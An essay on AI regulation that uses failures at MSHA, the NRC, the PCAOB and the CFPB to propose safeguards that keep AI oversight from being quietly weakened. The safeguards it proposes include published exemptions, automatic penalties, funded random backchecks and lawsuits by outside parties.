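Karnataka's fingerprint readers and Gujarat's audit reform both lost the officials who had championed them. AI oversight will lose some of its champions too, perhaps after an election or a few uneventful years. A designer should assume that whoever runs the regime then will find it a nuisance, and should make it hard for that person to weaken it unnoticed.

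Several American regulators lost political support in 2025 and 2026, and their experience gives some evidence about which protections hold. These are single cases, so they can show that a protection failed once but not how often it would work.

### Exemptions in public, with a limit

When a law allows no exemptions, officials may grant them quietly. The US Mine Act requires inspections of every underground mine four times a year and every surface mine twice, with no stated exceptions. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which does the inspections, created some. It required no inspection of mines it classed as "temporarily idle". If an inspector found a mine not operating, MSHA could count the visit in place of an inspection.

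According to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023), the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) reported completing nearly 100% of required inspections while missing an estimated 1,589 over four years. In one large group of mines, it had removed 982 inspections from its count because of visits that found mines idle. It did not report any of these publicly, although the same auditors had recommended in 2011 that it do so.

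MSHA had a reasonable excuse, since inspectors aren't allowed to announce their visits and will sometimes find a mine closed. The 982 were only about 2% of the inspections those mines required, so the legal duty mostly worked. But Congress didn't know about them, and officials can use the same methods with less excuse. Government Executive (2025) reports that two whistleblowers exposed missing inspections in the Pacific territories. After one employee refused to go along, another official changed the mines' status. AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, reports that MSHA also dropped the requirement for 176 mines that its staff could not at first reach, which led to gaps of two to four years.

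An AI law could require developers to publish every exemption within a month, listing the rule, model, reason, approver and end date. They would also have to publish any decision that a rule doesn't apply to a model, or they could use such decisions to avoid publishing an exemption. After a set number of exemptions in a year, only an outside body could grant another. Publication would cost little, though developers might have to withhold details that could help an attacker.

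The limit on exemptions is harder to defend, because any number is arbitrary and a developer may treat it as an allowance to use up. Officials in Karnataka had monthly limits too, and exceeded them almost whenever someone asked. The authority should probably start with publication and set the limit after a year or two, when it knows how many exemptions developers really need.

### Penalties that an official has to stop

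Penalties usually apply only when an official imposes them. A law could instead fine a developer automatically for each day its safety report is late, unless an official publishes a signed reason for stopping the fine. Officials could then no longer help the developer by doing nothing.

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows why this might matter. In August 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors for plans to check for cracks by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until the following spring. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the NRC had drafted an order to close the plant by December but settled for mid-February. The inspection revealed that acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel.

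The NRC's inspector general blamed the delay largely on staff's concern about the owner's costs, but the agency's chairman sharply criticised that finding, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. If the default had been for the plant to close on 31 December, staff could still have let it stay open, but someone would have had to sign a waiver.

Another NRC rule required reactors to close within 36 hours of finding a leak in this part of the system. It made no difference at Davis-Besse because nobody had traced the leak to its source. Automatic penalties therefore suit easily established facts, such as a missing report, and not judgements about whether a model is dangerous. They may also encourage developers to file empty reports on time, and they can be unfair to honest people, as workers in India's jobs scheme found when an upload failed. A quick appeal would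 help, although it would also give officials a new way to excuse breaches.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest a milder default, under which an audit's conclusions would expire automatically once the assumptions behind them stopped holding. A developer that had substantially changed its model could then no longer rely on last year's audit, even if no official had noticed the change.

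### Evaluators whom someone else assigns and pays

The Gujarat experiment supports taking the choice of auditor away from the company. Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and impose waiting periods on people who move between developers and auditors. They want a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise AI auditors. Duflo and colleagues explain that the board decides who may audit American public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it couldn't. The auditors it couldn't inspect mostly audited foreign companies, so inspections may not explain the whole difference.

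The PCAOB is also a test of levy funding. Public companies and brokers pay for it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its budget. For 2026 the SEC cut that budget by 9.4% to $362 million and the levy by 18.4% to $306 million, CFO Dive reports. The SEC also cut the pay of the board's chair by 52%. The SEC's chairman called its oversight of the board "a crucial check" on the board's power over audit firms, as quoted in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). The SEC also replaced the board's chair and other members, although JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that such changes are common under a new administration.

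A body that can tax companies needs supervision, but the levy gave the PCAOB little protection from its supervisor. An AI law could fix the levy as a share of developers' revenue, so that only legislators could cut it. The formula would sometimes raise too much or too little, especially while revenue is growing fast. A more serious problem is that whoever assigns the evaluators may one day prefer weak ones. Publishing the reasons for each assignment would make such a preference easier to notice but wouldn't prevent it.

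### Inspectors who stay at the plant

The closest precedent for embedded AI evaluators is the NRC's resident inspectors, who began as a trial in 1974. They work at nuclear plants every day, watch tests and maintenance, and publish their assessments every quarter (NRC, *Resident Inspector Program*). The arrangement has lasted half a century, and when the agency announced cuts to its inspection hours in March 2026, it also said it would keep at least two residents at each operating plant (NRC 2026).

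Resident inspectors were also at Davis-Besse while the hole grew. They saw rust, acid deposits and a leak, but GAO found that they didn't know what these signs meant and thought the owner had dealt with the causes. The leak had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, but the NRC did not pursue it aggressively because the limit was one gallon. The plant's air coolers had seldom needed cleaning before, but workers cleaned them 28 times in less than three years, and the NRC accepted this as routine maintenance.

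GAO mostly blamed a lack of knowledge and poor communication rather than friendship with the plant's staff. Familiarity is still a concern, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) has investigated inconsistent guidance on resident inspectors' tours of duty and objectivity. Embedded AI evaluators would need colleagues elsewhere who compare companies and ask why a number has tripled, even if it is still far below the limit.

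### Backchecks with their own budget

Gujarat approved backchecks and then put them off for years. An AI law should therefore set the number of backchecks, fund them separately and start them on the same day as its other provisions.

If a share f of reports is false and someone rechecks n of them at random, then:

**chance of finding at least one false report = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If 29% of reports are false, as readings were in Gujarat, nine backchecks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false report (1 − 0.71⁹). But an AI authority may receive only five reports of a particular kind in a year. If it rechecks one in five, as in Gujarat, it does a single backcheck, with a 29% chance of finding a false report. Rechecking all five raises the chance to 82%, which is the maximum because there is an 18% chance that none of the five is false.

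Because there are so few reports, the authority should sample the individual claims in them. It will need many more backchecks if false claims are rare.

| Share of claims that are false | Backchecks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 29% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |

Random backchecks can expose repeated lying but are likely to miss a single crucial lie. The authority should therefore always recheck the few claims on which a release depends and choose its other checks at random.

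Backchecks also have to make lying a bad bet. If the authority rechecks a false report with probability 0.2, the developer expects to lose by lying only if:

**0.2 × penalty > gain from lying, or penalty > 5 × gain from lying**

This assumes that a recheck always exposes the lie and that a penalty always follows. If each happens only half the time, a recheck rate of 0.2 gives a 0.05 chance of a penalty, and the penalty must exceed 20 times the gain. Even if both were certain, California's maximum fine of $1 million would deter only lies worth less than $200,000 at that recheck rate, a trivial sum for a frontier developer.

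The work need not take much staff time. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a person-year, so repeating such an assessment at five companies would take about two and a half person-years, though the authority would still have to find the people. A greater difficulty is that two honest teams may get different results from the same AI test. Heavy fines for every mismatch would teach evaluators to be vague, so the authority should fine heavily only when further repeats confirm the difference.

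Legal minimums seem to help. The US Atomic Energy Act requires mock attacks on nuclear plants at least every three years. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the NRC cut its resources for security inspections by about 50% but kept the three-year cycle. However, it reduced each inspection to one exercise, and it plans to later watch exercises that the plants run themselves. A law on backchecks should therefore also state who does them. It should secure funding too. Mine inspections are compulsory, but general government funds pay for them, and MSHA requested about 10% less for 2026.

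### Outsiders who can complain or sue

The head of an agency may want it to stop working. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, which should protect it from hostile budget votes in Congress. But its director must request the money, and in 2025 the administration stopped requesting it, arguing that the Federal Reserve was making losses and had no earnings to share. The bureau warned that it would run out of funds in early 2026, according to the National Law Review.

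People outside the bureau's leadership went to court. The staff union won a ruling that the bureau had to seek the funds (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Admin Must Seek CFPB Funds From Fed, Judge Rules*). A second judge ordered it to keep asking, with no end date (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds*, 2026). State attorneys general also sued. In June 2026 an appeals court blocked the dismissal of nearly two-thirds of the staff (Berry, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, 2026). By September a third judge had rejected the halt in funding, a policy that had "almost shuttered" the bureau, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*.

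The lawsuits protected the bureau's money and staff, but a judge can more easily order an agency to request funds than to look hard for breaches. AI laws could therefore let certain parties sue the authority for failing to perform a specific duty, such as publishing its exemptions or finishing its backchecks. State attorneys general, the authority's own staff and companies that build on a model would be good candidates. They wouldn't have to wait for a disaster or prove damages.

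Lawsuits are slow, and a developer's rivals might use them to harass a small authority. Allowing lawsuits only over duties that specify a date or a number, and offering a court order instead of money, would reduce that risk. Complaints are cheaper than lawsuits, and Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. But they also cite evidence that people in poorer areas complain less about their streets, so complaints can guide inspectors but can't replace random checks.

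### Early signs of decay

An outsider can look for signs of decay before anything goes badly wrong. The table lists five signs from the older schemes, with the data that would reveal each one in AI oversight.

| Sign | AI data that would show it | Public today? |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions rise while recorded breaches stay flat | A yearly count of exemptions, and of rules a developer decided did not apply | Mostly not, though Anthropic discloses some deviations in its risk reports |
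| Results bunch just inside a limit | Every model's test results beside the thresholds for stricter safeguards | In part, as developers choose much of what they publish |
| Officials file reports without reading them | The dates when officials received each report, asked questions and replied | No, and California's incident reports are exempt from its public records law |
| Officials quote coverage in place of accuracy | The share of safety claims that held up when someone rechecked them | No, because nobody routinely rechecks them |
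| Enforcement posts stay vacant | Filled and vacant posts in each enforcement team | In part, as the EU has given a total for its AI Office, but there seems to be no regular count of vacancies |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. As a model's abilities grow, it will at some point score just below a threshold, so one such result means little. Several models in a row with scores just below it would be more suspicious. Exemptions may also rise because developers are releasing more models, so they should be counted per release.

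Staff numbers are the easiest sign to follow. The number of US workplace safety inspectors fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). According to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, the NRC lost about 500 staff, net of new hires, in the two years to June 2026, and by July it had used neither of its new powers from Congress to hire people directly and pay them more. An agency that is short of staff and doesn't use its hiring powers may be losing interest, though NRC officials blamed a reorganisation and an unfinished planning tool.

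Outsiders should also notice when data disappears. Northey (2026) reports in *Miner's death prompts lawmaker questions about agency cuts* that MSHA has stopped publishing some inspection data. An AI law could name the figures that the authority must publish every quarter, so that a missing table would itself be a breach.

### Scheduled review and quiet relaxation

All these protections make a regime harder to weaken, but also harder to correct. Strict enforcement of the one-gallon limit would not have revealed the hole at Davis-Besse, and the RAISE Act's computing threshold already does not cover some of the most capable AI models. It therefore seems better to write the procedure into law, including who checks, how often and with what money, and to let an authority revise the tests and thresholds on dates set in advance.

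The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has recently relaxed its inspections both openly and quietly. In March 2026 its commissioners voted on published proposals and cut baseline inspection hours by about 38%, which would reduce a typical site's hours from 2,012 a year to about 1,250. The NRC argued that plants were performing well and that some inspections found very little. That is a fair reason for a review, but plants may perform well partly because they are inspected. The quiet change came in 2025, when NRC staff guided inspectors to complete the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of a number in the middle of the permitted range.

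Morgan Lewis explains that NRC staff will now make most changes themselves and may tell the commissioners in notes that the NRC doesn't always publish. This will make it easier to change things without the public noticing.

Even the NRC's open decision to reduce engineering inspections came before it had completed a planned review of its last changes, made in 2023. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell objected that nobody had adequately reviewed the results of those changes. Crowell supported a shorter inspection but wanted it to remain annual until a review was complete. The other commissioners prevailed, and NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) suspended the planned review and scheduled the 175-hour inspection every three years, reducing engineering inspection from 280 hours a year to about 58. A new review will follow 24 months after the change takes effect, and the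 staff may increase inspections again if safety declines significantly.

Crowell also recalled that investigators of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing new plants and neglecting existing ones. In its order, the Commission describes its focus as moving "from oversight to licensing". It is too early to know whether the cuts have harmed safety.

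Two members of Congress wrote to the NRC asking for a list of every changed requirement, the reason for each change and the results that would make the NRC restore the old rule (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Their request is a good model for AI oversight. An AI authority could publish the same information before it loosened any requirement, and wait for a review of each relaxation before starting the next.

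AI may change too fast for a review every two years. The authority could therefore tighten a rule at any time but loosen it only at a scheduled review. Developers would sometimes have to follow a useless rule for months, which is tolerable for most tests. If a rule were making models more dangerous, the authority could suspend it at once, but the suspension should end after 90 days unless the authority renews it in public.
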